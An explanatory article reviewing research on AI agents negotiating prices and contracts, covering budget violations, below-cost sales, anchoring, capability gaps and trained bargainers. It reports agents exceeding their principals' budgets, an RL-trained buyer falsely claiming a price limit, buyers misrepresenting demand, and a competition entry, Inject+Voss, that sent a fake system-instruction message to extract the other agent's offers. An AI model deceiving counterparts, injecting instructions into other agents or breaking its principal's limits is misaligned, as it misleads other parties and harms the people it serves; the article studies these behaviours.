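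Buyers' agents can overpay without revealing anything. Many agents with budgets at or above the listed price treated the limit as a target and accepted the seller's first offer below it. A buyer with $1,200 may then pay $980 for the laptop when another round or two would have lowered the price to $930. The highest and lowest average discounts across budget levels differed by nearly nine percentage points. Part of that gap arose because agents obeyed low limits. But the seller never saw the budget, so if a limit above the listed price led a buyer to pay more, the cause must be something the buyer's own agent did or disclosed.

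Agents also broke their price limits. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally costs $1,000, but her agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900. The table shows the percentage of each model's negotiations as a buyer in which it exceeded its budget, and the percentage of its negotiations as a seller in which it sold below wholesale cost.

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
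|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |

These averages understate the danger to a buyer with little money. No model exceeded its budget at the retail or high level, so all the violations occurred at the other three, where the rate was about 20% for Qwen2.5-7B and 10% for GPT-3.5. This may also explain why Zhu and colleagues write that GPT-3.5 broke its limit in over 10% of cases, while their table gives 6.25%.

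Capability doesn't predict this error very well. GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model, broke its budget least often, while o3 and o4-mini did so about eight times as often. An agent that haggles well can evidently still exceed its budget. A check outside the model could block these purchases whichever model was bargaining, so this mistake is easier to prevent than poor judgment about when to accept an offer.

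Even a low rate of budget violations can cost more than a small, persistent overpayment. If 11.76% of negotiations ended $400 over budget, as in the iPhone example, the average excess would be $47 per negotiation, whereas paying 2% too much for a $1,000 phone costs $20. The paper reports how often agents exceeded their budgets but not by how much, so the actual cost is unknown. The cost also depends on what the budget meant. If $500 was the most the phone was worth to the buyer, she loses by paying $900. If she values it at $950, she still gains from the purchase, though she may be unable to pay her rent.

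A seller loses money when it accepts a price below cost, unless it expects some later benefit such as repeat business. The strongest models seldom made this mistake. The rate of below-cost sales rose when the buyer had the low budget, reaching almost 18.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and even o4-mini, which otherwise never sold below cost, occasionally did so. At that budget, a single deal can violate both sides' instructions. If the agents settle on $20,000 for the Camry, the buyer's agent exceeds its budget by $2,723 and the seller's agent sells the car for $1,596 below cost.

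The remaining failure is negotiating for too long. Zhu and colleagues call a negotiation deadlocked if it reaches 30 rounds without a deal or a refusal. Many deadlocks happened because buyers' agents kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum. Qwen2.5-7B did this most, particularly with low budgets. When the budget is below the seller's cost, a deadlock has the same result as walking away, apart from the wasted computation. It does more harm when another seller has the same item and sells it to someone else in the meantime, or when the agent should have accepted the seller's minimum.

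Agents that bargained better also made fewer of these mistakes overall. The researchers combined four of the error rates (exceeding the budget, selling below cost, paying more than the listed price and deadlock) into a risk index, which had a correlation of −0.67 with their negotiation score. With only six models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in seven. The two measures also overlap, since paying more than the listed price lowers an agent's average discount by definition.

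### Opening prices and concessions

An agent can avoid all these mistakes and still bargain badly. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3 negotiate the sale of a car. The model has 235 billion parameters, making it much larger than Zhu's weak models. The agents had to agree on the price and nine other terms, including the delivery date, the warranty, the colour and the model of car. Each agent had random private priorities among these terms. The researchers scored every agreement for each side from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the best contract that side could hope for).

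In some negotiations, one or both agents also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. This should help an agent find better trades. For example, a seller that learns the buyer badly wants an extended warranty, which costs the seller little, can offer it in return for a higher price. The researchers ran 100 negotiations under each condition.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
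|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the buyer made no measurable difference to either side. Knowing what the buyer wanted did not help the seller. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose clearly and the seller's fell, though the fall is small enough that it could be due to chance. Negotiations also failed more often. If these scores are averages over completed deals, like those in the researchers' second experiment, then counting each failure as zero for both sides leaves the buyer's average almost the same, at 0.57 when the seller lacks the list and 0.56 when the seller has it, while the seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31.

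The informed agents registered the other side's priorities but failed to use them well in their offers. Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before it replies, and by the middle of the negotiation, the informed agents' statements there about the other side's five main priorities were more than 70% accurate. This is partly because their instructions listed those priorities, but agents without the list also did better than chance. In their offers, sellers tended to move towards what they believed the buyer wanted, while buyers moved away from what they believed the seller wanted. Offers that made a concession rarely also improved the terms that mattered most to the agent's own side.

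For example, when the two sides wanted different options for the model of car, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its preference in 63% to 91% of cases. A capable seller would ask for a higher price in return for giving way. But average prices differed by less than $1,000 between sellers that gave up their preferred model or interior and sellers whose buyers gave way. Sellers seem to have used the information to decide what to concede, but not to ask for anything in return.

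Cosentino and colleagues also tried a simple remedy. Before each offer, both agents had to name a term they would concede and a term they wanted in exchange. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient, and among informed agents the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. One agent would propose a sensible trade, and the other would answer with a different one instead of building on it. Cosentino and colleagues cite earlier work by Deng and colleagues in which language models did exploit private information when negotiating only over price. The difficulty may therefore be coordinating several terms over many turns.

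In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price followed the opening price closely but depended only weakly on how much either side cared about price. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, the tendency for a first number to pull later judgments towards it. The researchers did not set the opening prices themselves, which would have tested cause and effect more directly, but the result fits the lab-grown ruby in Project Deal, where the asking prices accounted for much of the gap between Opus and Haiku. A model that habitually opens with ambitious prices could get better deals without understanding the other side any better. In the simulation by Zhu and colleagues, both agents saw the listed price from the start, and this shared anchor may have kept the differences between buyers small.

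Cosentino and colleagues used the same model on both sides, so their experiment doesn't measure what a capability gap costs. But it shows that an agent far more capable than those in Zhu's weak group can understand a negotiation and still make needless concessions. A stronger opponent could benefit just by accepting those concessions, without having to outwit the agent.

*Strategic Tradeoffs* (2025) found that language models concede more readily than humans or purpose-built bargaining software. A person who delegates to such a model could do worse than by negotiating herself, even if the other side uses the same model. But conceding also saves some deals that a tougher negotiator would lose. *PieArena* (2026) found that several language agents matched or exceeded top business students on scenarios from business school negotiation courses. Both results can be correct, because *PieArena* tested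 newer agents on different tasks. A model that does well in a classroom case may still need testing on the kind of sale it will be used for.

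## Whether a stronger agent enlarges the gain or takes more of it

A more capable agent can enlarge the total surplus, take a larger share of it, or do both. When one side upgrades to such an agent, the other side is better off only if it gains more from the larger surplus than it loses from getting a smaller share.

In the supply contract, an order of 80 units creates a surplus of $2,400, while an order of 60 units creates only $1,800. Suppose two weak agents settle on 60 units and split the surplus evenly. The seller then switches to a stronger agent, which persuades the buyer's agent to order 80. The table shows two possible outcomes for the buyer.

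| Agents | Total surplus | Buyer's share | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | $1,800 | 50% | $900 | $900 |
| Stronger seller, moderate terms | $2,400 | 40% | $960 | $1,440 |
| Stronger seller, harsh terms | $2,400 | 35% | $840 | $1,560 |

The buyer's share is smaller under both sets of terms, but it gets $60 more than before on moderate terms and $60 less on harsh ones. It breaks even at a share of 37.5%, which is its old share multiplied by the ratio of the old total to the new one. The closer the weak agents already were to the best contract, the less a stronger agent can add to make up for a worse division. When efficiency rises only from 91% to 99%, a party that used to get half the surplus ends up with less money than before if its share falls below 46%.

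### What more capable models create and take

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues looked for both effects in more than 5,000 games between over 30 models. The models divided a set of items, bargained over a treaty, or took part in participatory budgeting, in which a group decides which shared projects to pay for. The researchers ranked the models by their rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They also varied the number of agents, up to ten, and how far the agents' interests conflicted.

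Stronger models left less of the joint surplus unclaimed, but they also took more from weaker opponents. Play shifted from fair to exploitative as capability increased within the range of current leading models, so the problem already exists. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

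Calling play exploitative requires a benchmark for a fair result. A Princeton senior thesis with the same title and a very similar design, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), used the *Nash bargaining solution* in two of its three games. This solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. According to *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026), it is the only solution that meets four conditions, including wasting no surplus and treating identical parties alike.

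Suppose a camera is worth 60 points to Ana and 30 to Ben, while a set of books is worth 40 to Ana and 70 to Ben. If Ana gets the camera and Ben gets the books, the product of their points is 60 × 70 = 4,200. If they swap, it is 40 × 30 = 1,200, and if either of them gets both items, it is zero. The benchmark is the split with the highest product, so it gives Ana 60 points and Ben 70. If a stronger agent won both items for Ana, she would have 40 points more than under the benchmark, but the combined value would fall from 130 to 100. For participatory budgeting, the thesis used Lindahl cost sharing, in which people contribute to a project according to what it is worth to them.

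A weaker side can fall below such a benchmark and still earn more than it would have against a weak opponent. Extraction in this sense therefore doesn't always mean losing money. To tell whether it does, one has to compare the weaker side's result before and after the other side's upgrade.

The type of negotiation also mattered. Zhang and colleagues found that treaty bargaining remained more stable than the other two games when agents differed in capability. In the thesis, however, the signs of exploitation were strongest in item allocation and in "diplomatic accords", which looks like an earlier version of the treaty game. Both findings could be true if exploitation in treaties is substantial but grows little as the capability gap widens, or the researchers may have changed the game. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* also reports that performance no longer rose steadily with capability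 when competition was high. An agent can find little joint surplus when the two sides want opposite things, however capable it is.

Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably improve its bargaining. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found the same in a one-shot game in which players claim items without talking and can lose by claiming the same ones. OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter model did much better than its 20-billion-parameter model, both for itself and for the two players together, but more reasoning improved neither result. Liang and Xu ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and found that higher effort led to faster agreements but did not significantly change how the two sides divided the surplus. They gave both sides the same level, so their test could not show whether an agent gains by reasoning more than its opponent.

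### Efficiency and loss-making contracts

The supply-contract experiments by Liang and Xu show these effects in dollars. Across 9,840 negotiations, they compared nine models with a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other side's offers. Feng, Lai and Lu derived this equilibrium in 2015 for negotiations the seller opens, and Liang and Xu derived one for negotiations the buyer opens. In equilibrium, the two sides agree after 1.25 rounds on average and waste almost none of the surplus.

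In the main self-play test, the models reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and realized 95.4% of the possible surplus, but took 2.98 rounds on average. The table separates these results by tier. Each supplier's baseline model came from an earlier generation than its flagship.

| Tier | Deals reached | Rounds | Efficiency | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
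| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |

Flagships used their extra rounds to get closer to the ideal order quantity. When demand was strong and that quantity was 80 units, flagships ordered 77.7 on average and baseline models ordered 70.5.

Efficiency doesn't capture much of the harm a weak agent does to its own principal. In one negotiation, a buyer's agent that expected weak demand offered $2,400 for 40 units and reasoned that this left it a small profit. The units sold for $60 each, so the buyer would break even only if all 40 sold. Expected revenue was $2,160.63, which meant an expected loss of $239.37. But 40 units was the ideal quantity, and the seller stood to make $1,200, so the contract was perfectly efficient and the seller got more than the entire surplus. For the same reason, loss-making deals accounted for less than two points of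 the baseline models' nine-point shortfall in efficiency, even though they made up nearly a fifth of those models' deals.

Two of the three baseline models made almost all of these mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini agreed to a loss-making contract in 36.2% of its deals and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%, while Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash did so in only 2.9%. The first two are the only ones of the nine models in the study without a separate reasoning stage, but they are also the oldest, so the reasoning stage may not explain the difference. Within Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the rate fell from 5.4% to 1.7% to zero as the models got larger.

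Of the 138 loss-making deals, 109 were losses for the buyer. A seller can check an offer by multiplying the quantity by $30, but a buyer has to estimate sales under uncertain demand. GPT-4o-mini did very badly here, although it exceeded its budget less often than any other model in the consumer simulation by Zhu and colleagues. This may be because an agent can compare a price directly with a budget in its prompt but has to calculate an expected profit. The supply-contract prompts told agents to reject any loss, but that instruction is of little use to an agent that miscalculates the profit.

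A capable buyer can also reduce the total surplus by trying to increase its own share. A buyer that falsely claims to expect weak demand has to order fewer units than it otherwise would. Another model classified the buyers' messages and private reasoning, and labeled 11.1% of flagship buyers' turns and 4.5% of baseline buyers' turns as misrepresenting demand, though these labels are approximate. Flagship buyers still ordered closer to the ideal quantity, so their better choice of quantity outweighed any harm from additional bluffing.

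### When only one side upgrades

Self-play can't show what happens to the weaker party, so Liang and Xu also paired GPT-5.2 with OpenAI's mid-tier model, GPT-5-mini, in both roles. The table shows average results from 240 negotiations for each combination. The shares are averaged over individual deals, so they differ slightly from the ratios of average profits.

| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Buyer's share | Buyer's profit | Seller's profit | Combined profit |
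|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | $655 | $777 | $1,432 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 35.2% | $562 | $931 | $1,493 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | $824 | $680 | $1,504 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | $607 | $926 | $1,534 |

The stronger agent increased the combined profit, but more than half of its own gain came at the weaker side's expense. If both sides start with GPT-5-mini and only the seller upgrades, combined profit rises by $61 and the seller's profit rises by $154, so the other $93 comes from the buyer. If only the buyer upgrades, combined profit rises by $72 and the seller loses $97. In both cases the weaker side ends up with a smaller share and 12% to 14% less money. A buyer with the better model got 52.3% of the surplus, while a buyer with the worse one got 35.2%.

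Matching the other side's upgrade helped sellers far more than buyers. Against GPT-5.2, switching from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 earned sellers $247 more but buyers only $45 more. When both sides upgraded, the buyer was still $48 worse off than when neither had. Liang and Xu found highly significant differences between the two unequal pairings but did not test these smaller comparisons, and $45 could easily be noise. The results also come from a single pair of models. Liang and Xu did not pair a baseline model with a flagship. In that match, the stronger agent could add more to the total gain, and the weaker one would be more likely to accept a loss.

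When Liang and Xu doubled the resale price to $120, buyers in GPT-4o-mini self-play earned an average of $2,782, even counting failed and loss-making deals, while buyers in GPT-5.2 self-play earned $2,059. They infer that a more capable buyer doesn't necessarily serve its principal best. But GPT-4o-mini also played the seller, so its buyers may have earned more because they faced a weaker opponent.

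### Matches between rival suppliers

When flagship models from different suppliers negotiated, how well a model did depended heavily on whether it was buying or selling. The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus for each pairing, including self-play.

| Seller's model | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
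| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-Max got the best terms of any model as a buyer and the worst as a seller, regardless of which model it faced. The 91% that buyers received in its self-play therefore reflects both its strength as a buyer and its weakness as a seller, a role in which it kept only 27% on average against the other two flagships. A general lack of capability can't explain this pattern, because it should have hurt Qwen3-Max in both roles.

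Liang and Xu describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest model in these matches, partly because it averaged 66.7% of the surplus as a buyer. But half of that average comes from buying from Qwen3-Max, the softest seller, and Qwen3-Max did not buy from itself in the cross-supplier matches. Qwen3-Max did better than Gemini-3-Pro when both bought from GPT-5.2. Gemini-3-Pro still has the best record across both roles. It got more than half the surplus from GPT-5.2 whether buying or selling, and an average of about 59% against Qwen3-Max. A firm that only buys would have done better with Qwen3-Max, though Qwen3-Max took more than four rounds on average to buy from the other two models, which could matter if delay is costly.

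The agents' written reasoning suggests how these styles work. Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus, while GPT-5.2's reasoning focused on fair splits and covering costs. As a seller, Qwen3-Max wrote little reasoning and tended to offer a price just above its cost. In the car negotiations Cosentino and colleagues studied, final prices also stayed close to opening prices, so an ambitious first offer may account for part of Gemini-3-Pro's advantage.

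Model families also differ in style in other strategic games. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Meta's Llama models competed aggressively in a game where two firms choose how much to produce, while most models from IBM's Granite and France's Mistral families cooperated. Llama models were among the best in that game but not in Chicken, where two players each try to make the other give way. Larger models were not reliably better, and a 3-billion-parameter Granite model beat several with 24 to 70 billion in a game where honest bidding is the best strategy. Qwen3-Max, which was a soft seller in the supply contracts, is a different model from the aggressive Qwen3.5 ones, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that a developer's models are tough or lenient in every setting.

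To test whether these styles come from persuasive language, Liang and Xu repeated the main self-play test without messages, so agents could only exchange numbers and accept or reject. Agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4% and efficiency from 95.4% to 92.8%. Qwen3-Max buyers still got 91% of the surplus, so their advantage did not depend on messages. But the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% for GPT-5-mini and from 39.8% to 64.1% for GPT-4o-mini, so these models evidently did better as sellers when they could send messages. For Google's two newer models, the buyer's share fell by 4 to 6 points.

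Liang and Xu conclude that model suppliers rank in the same order when agents cannot exchange messages, but their figures support this only in part. Without messages, buyers using Alibaba's models still have the largest average share, at 67%, while OpenAI and Google switch places. OpenAI's buyers average 40% with messages and 52% without, and Google's average 50% with messages and 46% without. The original order does hold among the three flagship models.

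### How patience divides the surplus

In many of the supply-contract negotiations, delay cost one side more than the other. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model shows why this matters even if both negotiators are perfectly skilled. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a surplus, and each round of delay makes it worth less to them. For a party with a patience of 0.9, $100 one round later is worth $90 now.

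Suppose the surplus is $100, the buyer's patience is 0.9, the seller's is 0.4, and the buyer makes the first offer. The seller will accept any offer worth at least as much to it as refusing and making its own offer in the next round. In that round, the seller would have to leave the buyer $84.38 and could keep $15.62, which is worth 0.4 × $15.62 = $6.25 to the seller now. The buyer therefore offers $6.25 and keeps $93.75. These figures are consistent because the buyer could reject the seller's offer and keep $93.75 a round later, which would be worth 0.9 × $93.75 = $84.38 to it, the amount the seller would have to leave it.

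In general, let *x* be the buyer's share when the buyer proposes and *y* the seller's share when the seller proposes. Each proposer offers the other just enough to accept, so *x* = 1 − δ<sub>S</sub>*y* and *y* = 1 − δ<sub>B</sub>*x*, where δ<sub>B</sub> and δ<sub>S</sub> are the buyer's and seller's patience. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

buyer's share = (1 − δ<sub>S</sub>) / (1 − δ<sub>B</sub>δ<sub>S</sub>).

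If the two sides swap levels of patience, the buyer gets only 0.1/0.64, or about 16%. The table compares the formula with the results from self-play. The equilibrium column also allows for the buyer's private information and averages over who goes first.

| Buyer's patience | Seller's patience | Formula, buyer first | Equilibrium | AI buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 94% | 91% | 71% |
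| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% | 51% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 27% | 25% | 51% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 16% | 13% | 40% |

The agents knew both sides' levels of patience and responded in the direction theory predicts, but they divided the surplus far more evenly than it predicts. An impatient party was therefore better off with these agents than with perfectly rational ones. Flagship pairs also lost their advantage in creating value when Liang and Xu reduced profits for each round of delay. Because they bargained for longer, they realized about 65% of the possible surplus, as did baseline pairs. In practice a round takes seconds, so this penalty applies only where something else makes delay reduce the value of a deal.

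Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in how the surplus was divided, and the model's tier for only 8%. But the four factors in this calculation (patience, tier, the buyer's type of demand, and who went first) together explain just 15.4% of the total variation in the buyer's share, with patience accounting for 13.8 points. The remaining variation, almost 85%, comes from other causes, including luck and differences between models in the same tier.

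The figure also depends on which levels of patience the researchers chose. When the seller was patient, reducing the buyer's patience from 0.9 to 0.7 lowered the buyer's share only from 51.5% to 51.3%. If the experiment had compared only those two levels, patience would have explained almost nothing. Its large effect comes from the settings in which one side's patience is 0.4, where that side loses 60% of the value after a single round of delay, and few real negotiations are that urgent.

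The supplier is not among the four factors either, but a rough estimate from the published averages suggests that the choice of supplier mattered at least as much as patience. In this estimate, differences between suppliers account for about 13% of the variation in the buyer's share, and differences between patience settings account for about 10%. The patience figure is below 13.8%, apparently because these averages include loss-making deals.

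The calculation also comes from self-play, so the 8% for tier is the difference between two flagships bargaining with each other and two baseline models bargaining with each other. It does not measure a flagship's advantage over a weaker opponent. In the unequal OpenAI pairings, that advantage was 17 points, while the gap between the most and least favourable patience settings was about 40 points.

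### Why the better model won in other experiments

The finding that capability did not decide matches between suppliers does not necessarily contradict the other experiments. In Project Deal, Zhu and colleagues' comparison of Qwen2.5 sizes, and the matches between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, both agents came from the same supplier and probably bargained in similar styles, so the more capable one tended to win. However, as the Qwen3 models grew larger, the buyer's share in self-play rose from 63% to 67% to 91%, so bargaining style can change with size even within one model family.

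General ability still predicted bargaining success well in the main consumer simulation, even though it included models from different suppliers. But those models ranged from GPT-3.5 to o3, a gap wide enough to outweigh most differences in style. The three flagships in the supply contracts were much closer in ability, so style could have more influence on the result. The trend that Zhang and colleagues found across more than 30 models also allows for exceptions, because differences between individual models partly average out in a sample that large.

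So a principal choosing between a supplier's flagship and its cheaper model has good reason to expect better terms from the flagship. A general ranking is a poor guide for choosing between flagships from different suppliers, and it is more informative to look at how each model has performed in the role the principal needs. Liang and Xu did not test a flagship from one supplier against a cheap model from another, so we can't tell from their experiments how wide a capability gap must be before it outweighs a difference in style.

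## What training and the principal's instructions contribute

Two people who use the same model can still have unequal AI negotiators. One copy may have had further training in bargaining, or one person may have written better instructions. The more such training and instructions matter, the less that access to the same models would even out results.

### Training a specialist bargainer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer's agent built on Qwen3-30B, an Alibaba model with 30 billion parameters. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The researchers gave the agent no examples of good bargaining to copy. For a buyer's budget *B*, a seller's cost *C* and an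 agreed price *P*, the score was

score = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|.

When the budget is above the cost, this is the buyer's surplus share. A negotiation without a deal scores zero, and a buyer that offers more than its budget scores −1. One product was a cologne with a listed price of $70, a budget of $56 and a cost of $23.24. Buying it for $50 scores 0.18, and buying it for $30 scores 0.79. If the cost is above the budget, every deal scores below zero, so the agent does best to walk away.

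The seller was an untrained copy of the same model. Software prevented the seller from selling below cost, so the buyer could not profit from that mistake. Neither side knew the other's limit, and they had six rounds to agree. In each training step, the buyer negotiated eight times over each of 64 products, and the algorithm compared every result with the others for the same product. That is about 30,000 negotiations over sixty steps, with products drawn from 802 Amazon listings.

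Liu and colleagues describe four phases of training. The agent initially opened close to its budget, but in the first 12 steps it learned to open much lower. Between steps 12 and 20, its offers were so low that sellers often walked away, and its score stopped rising. It then raised its opening offers slightly until about step 30, and more negotiations ended in deals. Closing more deals can raise the average score even if the agent gets less from each one. For example, an agent that takes 90% of the surplus but reaches a deal in half its negotiations averages 0.45, while one that takes 60% and reaches a deal in 90% of them averages 0.54. In the last 30 steps, the agent lowered its opening offers again and bargained for longer, but still reached a deal in about 90% of its negotiations.

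The researchers attribute the last phase to persuasion. In the cologne negotiation, the trained agent opened at $10, moved to $25, then said it could go no higher than $30 and bought at that price. The untrained model opened at $50 and paid its full $56 after one counteroffer. The trained agent's claim about its limit was false, and nothing in the score discouraged false claims. But the transcripts don't show that its words lowered the price. The seller had only six rounds to make a sale, so holding out in silence might have worked too. Repeating the negotiations without messages, as Liang and Xu did with the supply contracts, would help separate the two explanations.

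The table compares the trained agent with some of the other buyers on 128 products that it had not seen in training.

| Buyer's model | Parameters | Average score | Deals reached | Buyer's share in completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 30 billion | 0.77 | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | not given | 0.40 | 92% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1 trillion | 0.34 | 91% | 37% |
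| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 671 billion | 0.32 | 92% | 33% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 0.11 | 79% | 17% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 30 billion | 0.01 | 73% | 24% |

Training raised the buyer's share by 60 percentage points, while replacing the untrained model with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised it by only 20. Training also cut how often the agent exceeded its budget from about 10% to 0.1%, so it both made the agent bargain harder and corrected one of the plain errors that Zhu and colleagues found.

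The products in this test were new to the agent, but the seller was the same model it had trained against, with the same instructions, so the agent may have learned that seller's particular weaknesses. When GPT-5.4 was the seller instead, the trained agent's share fell to 41%, but GPT-5.4's own share as a buyer also fell, from 44% to 18%. The published figures for the test with GPT-5.4 as seller are inconsistent. The trained agent reached a deal in only 75% of negotiations, yet its average score, which should count failures as zero, equals its share in completed deals. If the share is correct, the score should be about 0.31, still well above the 0.18 published for GPT-5.4. The trained agent therefore kept its advantage against a different seller, but it failed to reach a deal more often than GPT-5.4, which failed in only about 9% of cases.

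Liu and colleagues also instructed sellers to beg, to insult the buyer, or to refuse almost every offer. The trained agent kept its lead against all three. Against the stubborn seller it still got 13% of the surplus in completed deals, while GPT-5.4 got less than 2%.

The general models were instructed to get the lowest price they could, but not how to do it. The trained agent first learned to open with a low offer, an instruction that would fit in one sentence of a prompt. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap GPT-5.4 would have closed with that instruction.

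### Who could afford a trained agent

The experiment suggests an advantage for anyone who makes many similar deals, though it does not compare firms with households. If training an agent cost $60,000 and saved $3 per deal (both figures are invented), a retailer would recover the cost after 20,000 deals, while a household that haggles over 20 purchases a year would need 1,000 years. The retailer can also use records of its past negotiations and train its agent only for its own role and goods.

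This advantage isn't inevitable, because a company could train a single agent for buyers and sell it to a million households, which would reduce the training cost to six cents each. Liu and colleagues used public product listings, so a competitor could try the same method without a large firm's private records.

Households also mostly buy from firms, so they would have most reason to worry about trained sellers, but the experiment trained only a buyer. Training may help a seller less, because the untrained seller already kept 76% of the surplus in completed deals with the untrained buyer, which leaves less room for improvement than the buyer had.

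### What the winning prompts did

Instructions are much easier to add than training. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, tested them in an international competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. Entrants supplied only a prompt. According to Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, they could refine it in practice negotiations over a used lamp before submitting it to a round-robin tournament. The agents in the tournament bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job.

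The organizers measured how much value each agent claimed for itself, how much the two agents created together, how efficiently they negotiated, and what impression each made on its counterpart. Agents with more *warmth* (friendliness and empathy) tended to do better on all the main measures, while *dominance* (roughly, how forcefully an agent presses its own interests) was especially useful for claiming value. Negotiations whose transcripts showed signs of warmth, such as gratitude and questions, ended in a deal more often. Long conversations, which were more common with dominant agents, ended without agreement more often.

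The table gives four of the prompts, as described in the paper and in MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

| Agent | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NegoMate | Prepare systematically and keep the analysis hidden | Overall winner |
| Inject+Voss | Trick the other agent into revealing its offers | Among the best at claiming value, but in the bottom 12% for the counterpart's satisfaction |
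| Therapist 2.0 | Build rapport, then exploit what the other side reveals | Effective at reaching deals and at both claiming and creating value |
| The Art of the Deal | Win by ruthless tactics, regardless of fairness | Many failed negotiations and little value claimed |

NegoMate's prompt made the agent work through a checklist before it bargained. The agent had to define its role and goals, rank the items, set an acceptable price range and a walk-away point, assess the other side's priorities, and choose a strategy. Negotiation textbooks have long recommended this preparation, but people often skip parts of it. NegoMate ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and second among all agents for counterpart satisfaction.

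Inject+Voss is the prompt-injection entry that PYMNTS described. The agent sent its counterpart a message that looked like a system instruction. In it, the agent asked for a list of three offers, from the counterpart's opening offer to its best and final one, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. If the counterpart proposed anything worse than its best offer, the agent asked how it was supposed to do that, a question the negotiation writer Chris Voss recommends. The entry's author was the chief information officer of Pactum, the company behind Walmart's negotiating software. Pungas writes in *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’* that the entry won first place for value claimed.

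Which prompt is best therefore depends on what the principal wants. The overall ranking balanced the value an agent claimed against its counterpart's satisfaction, as reported by another AI agent. A firm that hopes to deal with the same supplier again may care about the supplier's satisfaction. Someone selling a chair to a stranger has less reason to, and would have preferred Inject+Voss as long as the trick kept working on other agents. Every negotiation in the competition was a single encounter, so the competition did not test whether an agent that used the trick would lose future deals.

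The result for warmth is also a correlation, because the organizers did not assign warmth at random. People who wrote warm prompts may have written more careful ones in other ways. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) points to a better test, because AI agents can hold an assigned personality throughout a negotiation, even one that combines great warmth with great dominance, which people rarely sustain. Researchers could then vary each trait while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organizers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

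### The same model with different principals

Entrants in a competition are probably more interested in prompts than most people. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) set up an experimental market in which each participant wrote two prompts for agents negotiating over a used Toyota Camry, one for the buyer and one for the seller. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $22,000, so each deal divided a surplus of $4,000. Participants saw examples of good and bad prompts and could simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting.

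Imas and colleagues gave everyone the same goal, so that differences in taste would not affect the results. A participant's bonus was the average surplus from the two roles divided by 1,000. Someone whose agents took half the surplus in both roles earned $2, and someone whose agents took three-quarters earned $3. Because the surplus was fixed, whatever one participant's agents gained in a completed deal came from another participant.

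Agents with the same model and the same goal reached deals at least as widely spread as those people reached when they negotiated over the same car themselves, according to *Agentic Interactions*, Bronevetsky's (2026) summary of a talk by Imas. The summary reports that people most often split the surplus evenly, while the agents' results were spread broadly, with several peaks. If the model determined the outcome, the agents' deals should have been similar, apart from random variation in the model's replies.

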